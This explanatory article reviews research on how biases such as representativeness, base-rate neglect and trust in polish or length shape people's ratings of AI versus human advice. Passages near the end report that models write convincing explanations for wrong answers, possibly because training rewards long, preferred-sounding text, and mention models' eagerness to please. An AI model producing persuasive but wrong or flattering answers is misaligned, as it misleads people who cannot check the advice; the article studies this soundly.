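# How cognitive biases shape people's judgements of AI-generated advice

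## What does it mean to misjudge a piece of advice?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement. It pushes many people's answers in the same direction, so asking more people does not remove it. Psychologists have studied such errors for more than half a century, mostly in judgements about chance and about other people. The same errors can affect how people judge advice from language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask these systems for personal advice. Researchers often assess such advice by asking people to score it, but the scores also depend on the habits of the people giving them. Some readers trust advice because it looks like an expert's writing, and some score it higher or lower because of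 who they think wrote it.

Suppose Ruth has woken at three every night for a month and asks what to do. A colleague who once had the same trouble sends a two-sentence reply telling her to get out of bed and read something dull in a dim room until she feels sleepy, and to get up at the same time every morning however bad the night was. A language model opens with a line about how draining broken sleep can be, then makes the same two suggestions and adds five more, under headings. A few hundred strangers then read both replies and, on average, rate the colleague's 4 out of 10 and the model's 5.

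Each of those strangers is a rater, and so is Ruth if she scores the replies herself. The colleague and the model are the actual sources. The source label is what the researchers tell the raters about the author, and it may be true or false. The believed source is whoever the rater thinks wrote the reply, whether or not the reply has a label.

### Three meanings of quality

Saying that the model's reply was of higher quality could mean at least three things. Rated quality is the score a reply receives. Correctness is how well the advice meets an expert or factual standard. A sleep clinician, for example, could go through both replies and strike out whatever is wrong. The outcome is what happens to Ruth if she follows the advice, which nobody will know for some weeks.

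Building a standard of correctness takes work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed unanimously on the best course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Some consulted one of these models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than those without one. So people can reach a wrong answer even when the model they consult is able to identify the right one.

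People can also follow advice readily without gaining more from it than they would from a casual conversation. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a health, career or relationship problem or, in a control group, about hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later reported following the advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group. This does not show that the advice was useless, since 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following some advice from the chat.

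Research that did not involve AI shows the clearest gap between score and benefit. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, had people play a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from anyone else, but the people who received it thought it had helped more, even though they didn't know how well their advisors had played. The best players had written more. Research assistants coded the advice for seven properties, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful the advice seemed. That number did not correlate with how much the advice helped. Ruth's raters could easily make the same mistake when comparing a reply that has seven suggestions with one that has two.

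### What goes into a rating

A simple equation keeps the possible causes of a score apart:

**rating = a × substance + b × presentation + c × believed source + noise**

Substance is what the advice tells Ruth to do and whether the reasons for it hold up, which would stay the same if the reply were completely reworded. Presentation is everything that rewording could change, such as length, headings, a confident tone and a sympathetic first line. Raters may take these features, called surface cues, as signs of quality. Believed source is 1 if the rater thinks a language model wrote the reply and 0 if the rater thinks a person did. The weights a, b and c are the number of points the rating changes for each unit of the corresponding factor. When c is positive, raters give higher ratings to replies they believe a language model wrote, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation. When c is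 negative, they give those replies lower ratings, which is called algorithm aversion.

Noise is the rest of the error, from causes such as a rater's mood or a lapse of attention. It tends to cancel out over many raters, whereas a bias remains because it is part of how they weigh information. Researchers have replaced human judges with equations that model how those judges use information, which *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes as correcting for human inconsistency. Such an equation removes the noise but would keep any bias the judge had.

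The equation takes its form from an old model in psychology, the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes the regression version of the model, which has two equations. One describes a person's judgement as a weighted sum of cues plus error, and the other describes the true state of affairs as a weighted sum of the same cues. This gives misjudgement a fairly exact meaning. A rater misjudges advice when a cue has more or less weight in the rating than in what the rater is trying to judge. In the game experiments, the number of suggestions had a good deal of weight in the ratings but none in the benefit.

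So a rater can judge well even if b and c are not zero. Headings may help a tired person find the right step, and a reader who cannot check medical advice has some reason to care whether a doctor wrote it. Raters err when they give these things more weight than they deserve, and how much they deserve depends on which of the three kinds of quality the rater is supposed to be judging.

This example uses invented numbers, with a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and c = 1. We score substance and presentation from 0 to 10 and ignore noise. The colleague's reply gets its 4, and the model's reply can reach 5 in several ways.

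| Reply | Substance | Presentation | Believed source | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's | 6 | 4 | person (0) | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 |
| Model's, with better substance | 8 | 4 | person (0) | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| Model's, with better presentation | 6 | 8 | person (0) | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| Model's, with credit for being AI | 6 | 4 | language model (1) | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Model's, with worse substance | 4 | 8 | language model (1) | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

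Anyone who sees only the 4 and the 5 cannot tell which of the last four rows is true. In the bottom row, the model's advice to Ruth is worse than her colleague's but still scores one point higher.

The equation assumes that a label changes the score by the same number of points whatever the text. That may be false, and researchers can test it by showing every text under every label (a crossed design). *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that labels mattered most for advice in the AI style. An expert label, compared with no label, raised that advice's overall quality score by a little under half the typical spread of the scores. If that pattern is general, c depends on the text, and the equation is only a first approximation.

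### The two biases

Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, gave the example of a shy, tidy man whom people take for a librarian, forgetting that there are many more farmers. They thought such shortcuts were generally useful but sometimes led to severe errors. A rater uses this shortcut when they conclude that the model's reply must be sound because it looks like something a sleep specialist would write, which makes b too large in the equation.

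Attribution bias is a systematic error in explaining where an output came from or what it shows about its author. One form is giving a reply more or less credit than it deserves because of its supposed author, which is an error in c. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes another form, in which people infer someone's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. A rater who decides from the model's line about broken sleep that its author is caring may be making this error, since the model's training and Ruth's request could be enough to produce the line.

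A high score alone does not show either bias. People may prefer the model's reply because it is better, as in the second row of the table, in which case they have made no mistake. One way to check is to ask experts. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters score replies to requests for advice without seeing who wrote them, using six statements about qualities such as clarity, effectiveness, tone and excessive eagerness to please. Expert scores are better evidence of substance than strangers' scores, but they are still ratings. The researchers wrote the six statements themselves because they found no established and validated framework for everyday advice.

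A low score is just as ambiguous, because accurate advice can be rated lower for being surprising or for supposedly coming from a machine. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which all the health advice was medically accurate, but some of it matched what most people expect and some went against it. The advice averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it came from a human nurse, 3.13 when it came from an "AI nurse" and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT. Whether the advice felt intuitive mattered more than its source.

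### Blind and labelled ratings

In a blind rating, the rater is not told who or what wrote the advice, while in a labelled rating the rater is told, truthfully or not. Researchers use both kinds of rating to separate the text effect, which is the difference the words make when the label stays the same, from the label effect, which is the difference the label makes when the words stay the same.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared blind, truthful and false conditions using literary passages instead of advice. Their 556 participants chose which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a given style. Participants picked the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with truthful labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The passages were the same in every condition, so the 13.7-point gap between the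 last two figures is a label effect. Haverals and Martin call this gap "attribution bias", a narrower use of the term than the one above. The gap combines two changes, because swapping the labels attributes GPT-4's passage to a human and Queneau's to an AI.

Labels do not always matter this much. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people rated relationship advice from AI higher than advice from humans, regardless of how it was labelled.

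Blind rating removes the label, but raters can still guess the source. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* had to pick out, at the end, the replies they believed a machine had written. A rater who suspects that a machine wrote a reply has a source in mind even without a label. Hiding the label also doesn't change how a reply is presented, so a blind rater could prefer the model's reply to Ruth entirely because of its headings and kind first line.

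### How large is a difference?

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between two averages into Cohen's d by dividing it by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the average.

In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) showed two groups the same relationship advice from ChatGPT. The group told that ChatGPT had written it rated its quality 5.41 on average, while the group told that an online worker had written it rated it 5.74. The standard deviations were 1.19 and 1.04, which combine to about 1.12, so the 0.33-point difference is about 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the "online worker" group would rate the advice higher than a random member of the "ChatGPT" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

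By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns against applying these values rigidly, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Cohen himself called them arbitrary. Lakens points out that a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at a d of 0.1.

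Lakens also warns that researchers calculate d in more than one way and give the results the same name. In another of Osborne and Bailey's studies, 168 people each rated one reply from ChatGPT and one from a human, without being told which was which. ChatGPT's replies averaged 6.02 for quality and the human replies 4.98. Osborne and Bailey report a d of 0.54 for this gap, which they get by dividing it by the spread of the differences between each rater's two scores, about 1.9. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, as in the example with the two labels, gives about 0.75. Comparing the published 0.54 with the label effect's 0.30 would make the blind preference for ChatGPT seem less than twice as large as the label effect, when on the same measure it was about two and a half times as large.

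## Do people rate AI advice above human advice?

When asked in general terms, people say they would rather get advice from a human. Osborne and Bailey found this preference in the first of five preregistered studies, whose plans they published before collecting the data. They asked 283 people to rate their preference on each of ten topics, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 62.87. Technology and software was the only topic on which people favoured AI, at 46.08. Cooking was near the middle, at 54.42, and the preference for a human was strongest for relationships, at 80.61. Nobody in this study read any advice, so it measured what people expect from AI, not how they judge its replies.

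Osborne and Bailey then tested AI on relationships, its weakest topic. They asked 95 online workers and ChatGPT what they would tell a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. ChatGPT's four-sentence reply told the friend to work out their own values and what they wanted from a relationship, so that they could show partners who they really were. In the blind comparison mentioned earlier, each of the 168 raters read this reply and one of the 95 human replies, picked at random. They rated ChatGPT's reply about one point higher for quality, and also higher for effectiveness (5.89 to 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7) and even authenticity (6.01 to 5.62).

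Every rater saw the same ChatGPT reply, so the study compares a single AI text with the typical text of an online worker. Osborne and Bailey repeated it with Claude and Gemini and found the same pattern, so the result is less likely to be due to one unusually good reply. Some of the workers may have used a language model to write their replies. The only human reply quoted in full recommends embracing vulnerability and fostering authentic connections, and it could easily pass for a chatbot's. If some workers did use one, the real gap between human and AI advice is probably wider than the study found.

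In the third study, the labelling experiment, 527 people rated a ChatGPT reply that was labelled as the work of either ChatGPT or another online worker. The ChatGPT label lowered the quality score. It also made people less willing to recommend the advice, with willingness averaging 5.32 under the ChatGPT label and 5.72 under the other. These drops can be compared only roughly with the leads in the blind study, because the two studies recruited different people from different websites.

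| Judgement | ChatGPT's lead over online workers when blind | Points lost with the ChatGPT label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Effectiveness | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Authenticity | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Labelling advice with its source reduced ChatGPT's lead in quality ratings by about a third. The drop in authenticity ratings was about twice the size of ChatGPT's lead, so people who know the source may well find ChatGPT's advice less authentic than a stranger's but still think it is better advice.

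### Against the rater's own advice

In the last two studies, people compared ChatGPT's reply with their own. In the fourth, 364 people wrote advice on the same dating problem and rated both texts, knowing which was ChatGPT's. They rated the two about equally for quality (5.60 for ChatGPT's, 5.47 for their own) and for effectiveness (5.62 and 5.65). They rated their own advice as much more authentic (6.31, compared with 5.25 for ChatGPT's).

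The 380 people in the fifth study did the same thing, but believed that another online worker had written ChatGPT's reply. This time they rated it above their own for effectiveness, by 5.84 to 5.55 (d = 0.25), and for quality, by 6.01 to 5.34 (d = 0.47). The article's text swaps the two d values, but its table has them in the order that fits the averages. People still rated their own advice as more authentic, though by a smaller margin, 6.33 to 5.94. So people who had just tried the task themselves judged ChatGPT's reply to be better than their own, as long as they did not know that ChatGPT wrote it.

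When people knew the source, the order of the tasks also affected their ratings. Those who wrote their own advice first rated the quality of ChatGPT's reply at 5.74, compared with 5.46 among those who read the reply first. Those who read it first also rated their own advice as less authentic, at 6.18 compared with 6.45. Osborne and Bailey suggest that the effort of writing reduced the bias against AI, and that people who read ChatGPT's reply first compared themselves with it. Neither effect appeared in the fifth study.

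### Students, columnists and an ethicist

A random online worker paid to write a few sentences about a stranger's problem is probably easy to outperform. Ruth's colleague, who has had the same trouble sleeping, would be a harder test, and a sleep clinician harder still. Other researchers have compared language models with people who should be better at the task.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used passages that explained why an action was or was not wrong, so they were not quite advice. Five of the ten actions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, harmed someone, while the rest, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, only broke a convention. The human passages came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters chose the best ones. They looked for passages of at least 150 characters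 that gave a moral reason, and also considered how good each passage was and how far they agreed with it.

The other passages came from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 and now several generations old. Aharoni and colleagues kept its first answer each time. These answers were originally much longer than the students', so the researchers told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters. Its passages were still a quarter longer on average, at 405 characters compared with the students' 324. The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets of passages and removed phrases like "In my opinion", because GPT-4 had started almost every answer that way.

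The 286 raters, chosen to resemble the US adult population, read the ten pairs without labels. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which writer was more virtuous, and they could also state no preference. The typical rater chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent writer in three more pairs than they chose the student. GPT-4's lead was two pairs for rationality and for agreement, and one pair each for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. Across all ten questions, GPT-4's median lead was 1.4 pairs out of a possible ten. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large (r = 0.64), but that statistic depends more on how consistently raters favoured GPT-4 than on the size of its lead.

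When the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven people guessed that an AI had written any of them, and 153 thought that undergraduates had written them all. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked the raters to identify it. 80.1% of them were right more often than not. Accuracy varied from 58% to 82% between pairs, and the clues that raters mentioned most were word choice and length. Raters could therefore recognise GPT-4's writing when asked to look for it, but so few had suspected an AI when they scored the passages that guesses about the source are unlikely to explain the scores. Aharoni and colleagues think that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped raters identify them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's passages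 to style.

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, picked 50 letters at random from ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist, and had GPT-4 answer them. About 400 raters each read one letter with both answers, unlabelled, and said which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers on all five measures. But its answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against the columnists' 142.

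Howe and colleagues therefore ran the survey again with 400 new raters and told GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had. Its answers now averaged 143 words and the columnists' 142, and raters still preferred GPT-4 on all five measures. The published test statistics imply that about 73% of raters thought its answer was better, ranging from about 69% for empathy to about 77% for completeness. Raters could not tell which answer came from a computer: 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second. Yet 77% and 85%, respectively, said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. As in Osborne and Bailey's first two studies, people said they preferred human advice but rated the AI's advice higher when they did not know its source.

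The columnists may have been at a disadvantage, because a newspaper column also has to entertain readers who did not write in. Raters choosing the more helpful or more complete answer had no reason to give credit for being entertaining.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes one of those ten columns, The Ethicist in the *New York Times*. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. In another experiment by the same team, 501 people slightly preferred moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5 to those of ordinary participants.

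The result against Appiah may be flawed, because some of the dilemmas come from a period that GPT-4o's training data covers, so the model could have learned from his published answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 only dilemmas published after its release. Their blind raters found its advice about as useful as Appiah's (d = 0.08, not significant). They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and adjusted its instructions until its answers were similar to his in length and layout, averaging 323 words to his 343 (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*). The two teams used different models, dilemmas and instructions, so it is not clear which of these explains the different results.

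### How much the opponent matters

Four of these experiments give enough detail to estimate roughly how often a blind rater prefers the AI's text to the human's. Howe and colleagues asked which answer was better, and Meincke and colleagues asked which was more useful. The estimate for Osborne and Bailey assumes that the differences between each rater's two quality scores follow a bell curve. The estimate for Aharoni and colleagues uses the question about agreement and splits the "no preference" answers evenly between the AI and the human.

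| Human comparison | AI text | Preference for the AI text | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | ChatGPT | about 70% | Osborne and Bailey |
| Best passages from 68 undergraduates | GPT-4, under a length cap | about 60% | Aharoni and colleagues |
| Ten advice columns | GPT-4, matched for length | about 73% | Howe and colleagues |
| The Ethicist | GPT-4, imitating the column | 57% | Meincke and colleagues |

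The columnists did worse than the undergraduates, so professional standing was probably not what mattered most. One likely reason for the result is that Aharoni and colleagues picked the best student passages, whereas Howe and colleagues chose columns at random. The tasks also differed, and a good adviser has less room to stand out when explaining why robbery is wrong than when advising on a family quarrel. The preference for AI advice was smallest in the experiment that matched the texts most closely in style as well as length.

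Anyone claiming that AI gives better advice than humans therefore needs to specify which humans, and how the researchers chose and edited their texts. Someone like Ruth would also want to know whom she could realistically ask instead. If her only alternative is whoever happens to be online, the relevant comparison is with random workers, even though they are the easiest for a model to outperform.

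### What a blind preference leaves open

Most of these blind experiments found a text effect in favour of the AI, which could come from the substance of the advice or its presentation. GPT-4's advice may have been sounder than the columnists', or equally sound but more smoothly written.

The second survey by Howe and colleagues shows that length alone doesn't explain the ratings. Two answers of 143 words can still differ in warmth, organisation and tone. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its higher ratings.

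In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating the average opinion of crowd workers as more reliable than Appiah's. He says a rater who reads quickly might have legitimate trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as a measure of correctness, especially for ethical dilemmas, where nobody has an answer key. It is a weaker defence of Appiah in particular, because a small expert panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's advice over his in 61 of 110 comparisons, according to Terwiesch and Meincke.

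None of these raters had the problem they were reading about. Terwiesch and Meincke would have preferred to ask the people who wrote to The Ethicist, but the letters were anonymous. A stranger can judge whether advice sounds useful, but does not know, for example, how the letter-writer's husband is likely to react to it.

### Newer models and more experienced judges

*When AI Gives Advice* tested a newer model, GPT-5, alongside GPT-4o, and used raters with more relevant experience. The 161 raters worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources, coaching and counselling, though the researchers concede that they may not technically be experts. The problems came from 50 posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each post, the researchers took the comment with the most votes and another that had scored higher than 90% of the comments in its thread. These comments set a higher standard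 than advice from random workers, because the forum's users had already voted for them.

Raters still rated both models above the top-voted comments, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5, the more advanced model, on almost everything, though raters found GPT-5 a little less eager to please. At the end, raters marked the models' replies as AI-generated far more often than the human comments, although they also wrongly marked about one in five of the human comments. Some may have suspected which replies were AI-generated while they were rating, but if so, this did not stop them from preferring the models' advice.

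Length may again have contributed. In the 25 posts for which the researchers counted words, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top human comments 113. In a follow-up with 49 raters, the researchers had a language model find and fill gaps in the top human comments, which nearly tripled their length, to 317 words. Raters ranked these edited comments best overall, ahead of edited replies by GPT-4o. When the model instead edited the same comments using suggestions from the first group of raters, and kept them to about 120 words, they ranked last. The longer versions may have contained better advice, or raters may simply have been impressed by their length.

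The AI's advantage mostly disappears when it is compared with clinicians. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* compared treatment plans by GPT-5 and expert clinicians for people preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. Each plan, called an exposure hierarchy, lists situations the patient fears in order of difficulty, for the patient to face in turn. Blinded raters found no significant difference in relevance, specificity, safety or overall quality, but rated the clinicians' lists modestly higher for covering the full range from easy to hard. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians who rated therapy messages without knowing who wrote them also saw no large differences between human and AI writing. These results don't prove that the AI and human texts were equally good, but they look quite different from the AI's clear advantage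 over online workers and columnists.

In two studies, people preferred financial advice in an expert style to advice in an AI style. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* reports that people rated the expert style higher on nine of ten measures, with a d of 0.27 for overall quality. They found the AI-style advice harder to read and more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money. They did not rate it worse overall than advice in the style of an online community, and they thought its source more knowledgeable. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) asked people to rank the same three styles for a new financial problem. Without labels, 47.8% put the expert style first, 31.5% the online community style and 20.7% the AI style. Both studies compare styles, so they are better evidence of which style people prefer than of whether human experts write better financial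 advice than a model.

People rated a newer model's advice well above human advice in live conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and the researchers truthfully told everyone which they would get. Participants rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice much higher (d = 0.89), and they also found it more rational and more trustworthy. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed their adviser was human, but ChatGPT's advantage in quality remained even among those who did.

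This d is not directly comparable with the blind results, because the label and the text changed together. But if the ChatGPT label lowered ratings here, as it did in Osborne and Bailey's study, the text raised them by more. The human advisers were again ordinary online participants. They averaged 64.5 words per conversation, while ChatGPT averaged 525. The odds of giving reasons for a recommendation were also about ten times as high for ChatGPT. Human advisers who explained their thinking would have been much harder to outscore.

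## How can resemblance to expert writing inflate a rating?

Ruth's raters will never find out how she slept, and most of them know little about insomnia, but they can still judge whether a reply reads like something an expert would write. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, proposed that people find an event likely when it resembles the population it comes from in essential characteristics and reflects the salient features of the process that produced it. A language model can easily write a reply about sleep that resembles expert replies in vocabulary and layout, and that also seems to reflect expert thinking because it goes through possible causes and gives a reason for each step.

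### Engineers, lawyers and Tom W.

A year later, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested what happens when resemblance conflicts with the numbers. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful man of 45 who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

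The two groups should have given very different answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can be written in terms of odds:

**odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence**

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same descriptions, so the evidence was equally strong for both. Only the starting odds differed, at 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other. The second group's final odds should therefore have been 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group thought there was a 50% chance that a man was an engineer, the second should have said about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

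The share of engineers in the whole set is a base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Giving it too little weight is called base rate neglect. When asked about a man with no description, the two groups used the base rate and answered 30% and 70%. But they ignored it when they were given a description, even a useless one. Kahneman and Tversky described a man named Dick as able, motivated and well liked, which gave no hint of his profession, and both groups gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer.

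When people judge by resemblance, they leave out base rates, because base rates don't affect resemblance. As Tversky and Kahneman explained, the number of farmers in the population does not change how much a shy, tidy man resembles a librarian.

People can also rely on evidence they consider poor. In another of the 1973 experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable student. They learned that a psychologist had based it on personality tests Tom took in high school, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each one now. Their ranking almost exactly matched another group's ranking of how similar he was to the typical student in each field (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education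 had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the psychology students estimated that predictions of a student's field from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, questioned how general base-rate neglect is. They asked whether it depends on how people picture the problem, especially whether they understand that the descriptions are a random sample. Raters of AI advice have less information than the participants in these experiments, since nobody tells them what share of a model's answers are sound.

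### Why polish stopped being a good sign

Well-presented writing used to be decent evidence of knowledge or effort, though never proof of good advice. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, draw on signalling theory, which began in evolutionary biology and which Judith Donath applied to online communication. The theory calls a signal "honest" if it is hard to manipulate or takes a lot of time, effort or other resources to produce. A person who wanted to write a clear, organised page about insomnia had to spend time on it, and someone who knew nothing about sleep would have struggled to fill the page.

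A language model can imitate an expert's writing in seconds, whether or not its advice is sound. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, argue that training rewards these models for coherent and plausible text over factual accuracy. A model's answer can be fluent and grammatically perfect even when its content is wrong. Nature Asia (2026) describes research suggesting that AI-assisted writing could also make assessments based on people's language less reliable in recruitment and mental healthcare.

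A rater who has spent years reading human writing may not have adjusted to AI-generated advice. They know that good advice tends to be polished, see that the reply to Ruth is polished, and conclude that it is probably good. They overlook how often bad advice is polished too. This did little harm when the writers were human, because their bad advice was not often polished.

### The same habit with different writers

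Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that half of all human answers are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones are polished. Half of the AI answers are also good, but 95% of both the good and the bad ones are polished. The table applies these rates to 200 human answers and 200 AI answers, and adds two cases with different shares of good answers.

| 200 answers | Good and polished | Bad and polished | Chance that a polished answer is good |
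|---|---|---|---|
| Human, half good | 80 | 20 | 80 out of 100 = 0.8 |
| AI, half good | 95 | 95 | 95 out of 190 = 0.5 |
| Human, 20% good | 32 | 32 | 32 out of 64 = 0.5 |
| AI, 80% good | 152 | 38 | 152 out of 190 = 0.8 |

Suppose half of human writers give good answers, and good answers are four times as likely to be polished as bad ones. A rater used to these writers learns that a polished answer has an 80% chance of being good. Suppose half of AI answers are also good, but good and bad ones are equally likely to be polished. A polished AI answer then has only a 50% chance of being good. A rater who still assumes 80% will be much too confident, and their ratings will probably be too high. The base rate is the same in both cases, but polish in an AI answer is as uninformative about the quality of the advice as Dick's description was about his job.

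If the writers are human but only 20% of their answers are good, perhaps because the question is hard, a polished answer has only an even chance of being good. Polish is as strong a sign of quality as before, but fewer answers are good to begin with. A rater who still says 80% is showing base-rate neglect in the strict sense, as the people who read about Jack did.

If 80% of AI answers are good, the rater's habit gives the right figure again, but only by luck. A polished AI answer has an 80% chance of being good because that is the share of all the AI's answers that are good, and the rater would have given the same figure if half of them were bad. The habit also doesn't help the rater find the 38 bad answers among the 190 polished ones. It fails badly on the ten unpolished AI answers. Eight of those are good, but the rater will distrust them, having learned that a plain human answer has only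 a 20% chance of being good.

So as models become more reliable, raters who trust polish will be wrong less often without getting any better at judging advice. Real models are unlikely to fit the example exactly. If a model writes slightly worse when its confidence in the facts is low, polish is still some evidence of accuracy, though probably much weaker evidence than it was with human writers.

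### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested one surface cue, length, using questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now long out of date. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants read each model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

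In the main test of length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. An explanation could be long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, leaving only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Different people saw the same answer at different lengths, so length had no bearing on whether an answer was right. People were nevertheless more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The evidence that long explanations raise confidence more than short ones was strong, with the results about 25 times as likely if this effect exists as if it does not.

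The extra hundred words or so in the long explanations made readers more confident in right and wrong answers alike, but did not seem to help them tell the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this difference is probably due to chance.

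The models' internal probabilities, which readers did not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were less accurate, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better on it than the rest.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly why models write such convincing explanations for wrong answers. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer long and detailed explanations, so the model learns to write them. If this hypothesis is right, raters' preferences have helped to produce the explanations that now mislead them.

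These were factual questions, and the researchers say it remains open whether the result holds for longer, open-ended ones like Ruth's. Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate several models over three rounds of increasingly complex tasks, and found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Evaluators also accepted some well-written answers as credible even though they contained errors.

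### Does style explain the preference for AI?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the reply to Aharoni and colleagues, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025. Style is a plausible explanation for the preference Aharoni and colleagues found, but GPT-4's passages also contained different reasons from the undergraduates', which could explain the result just as well.

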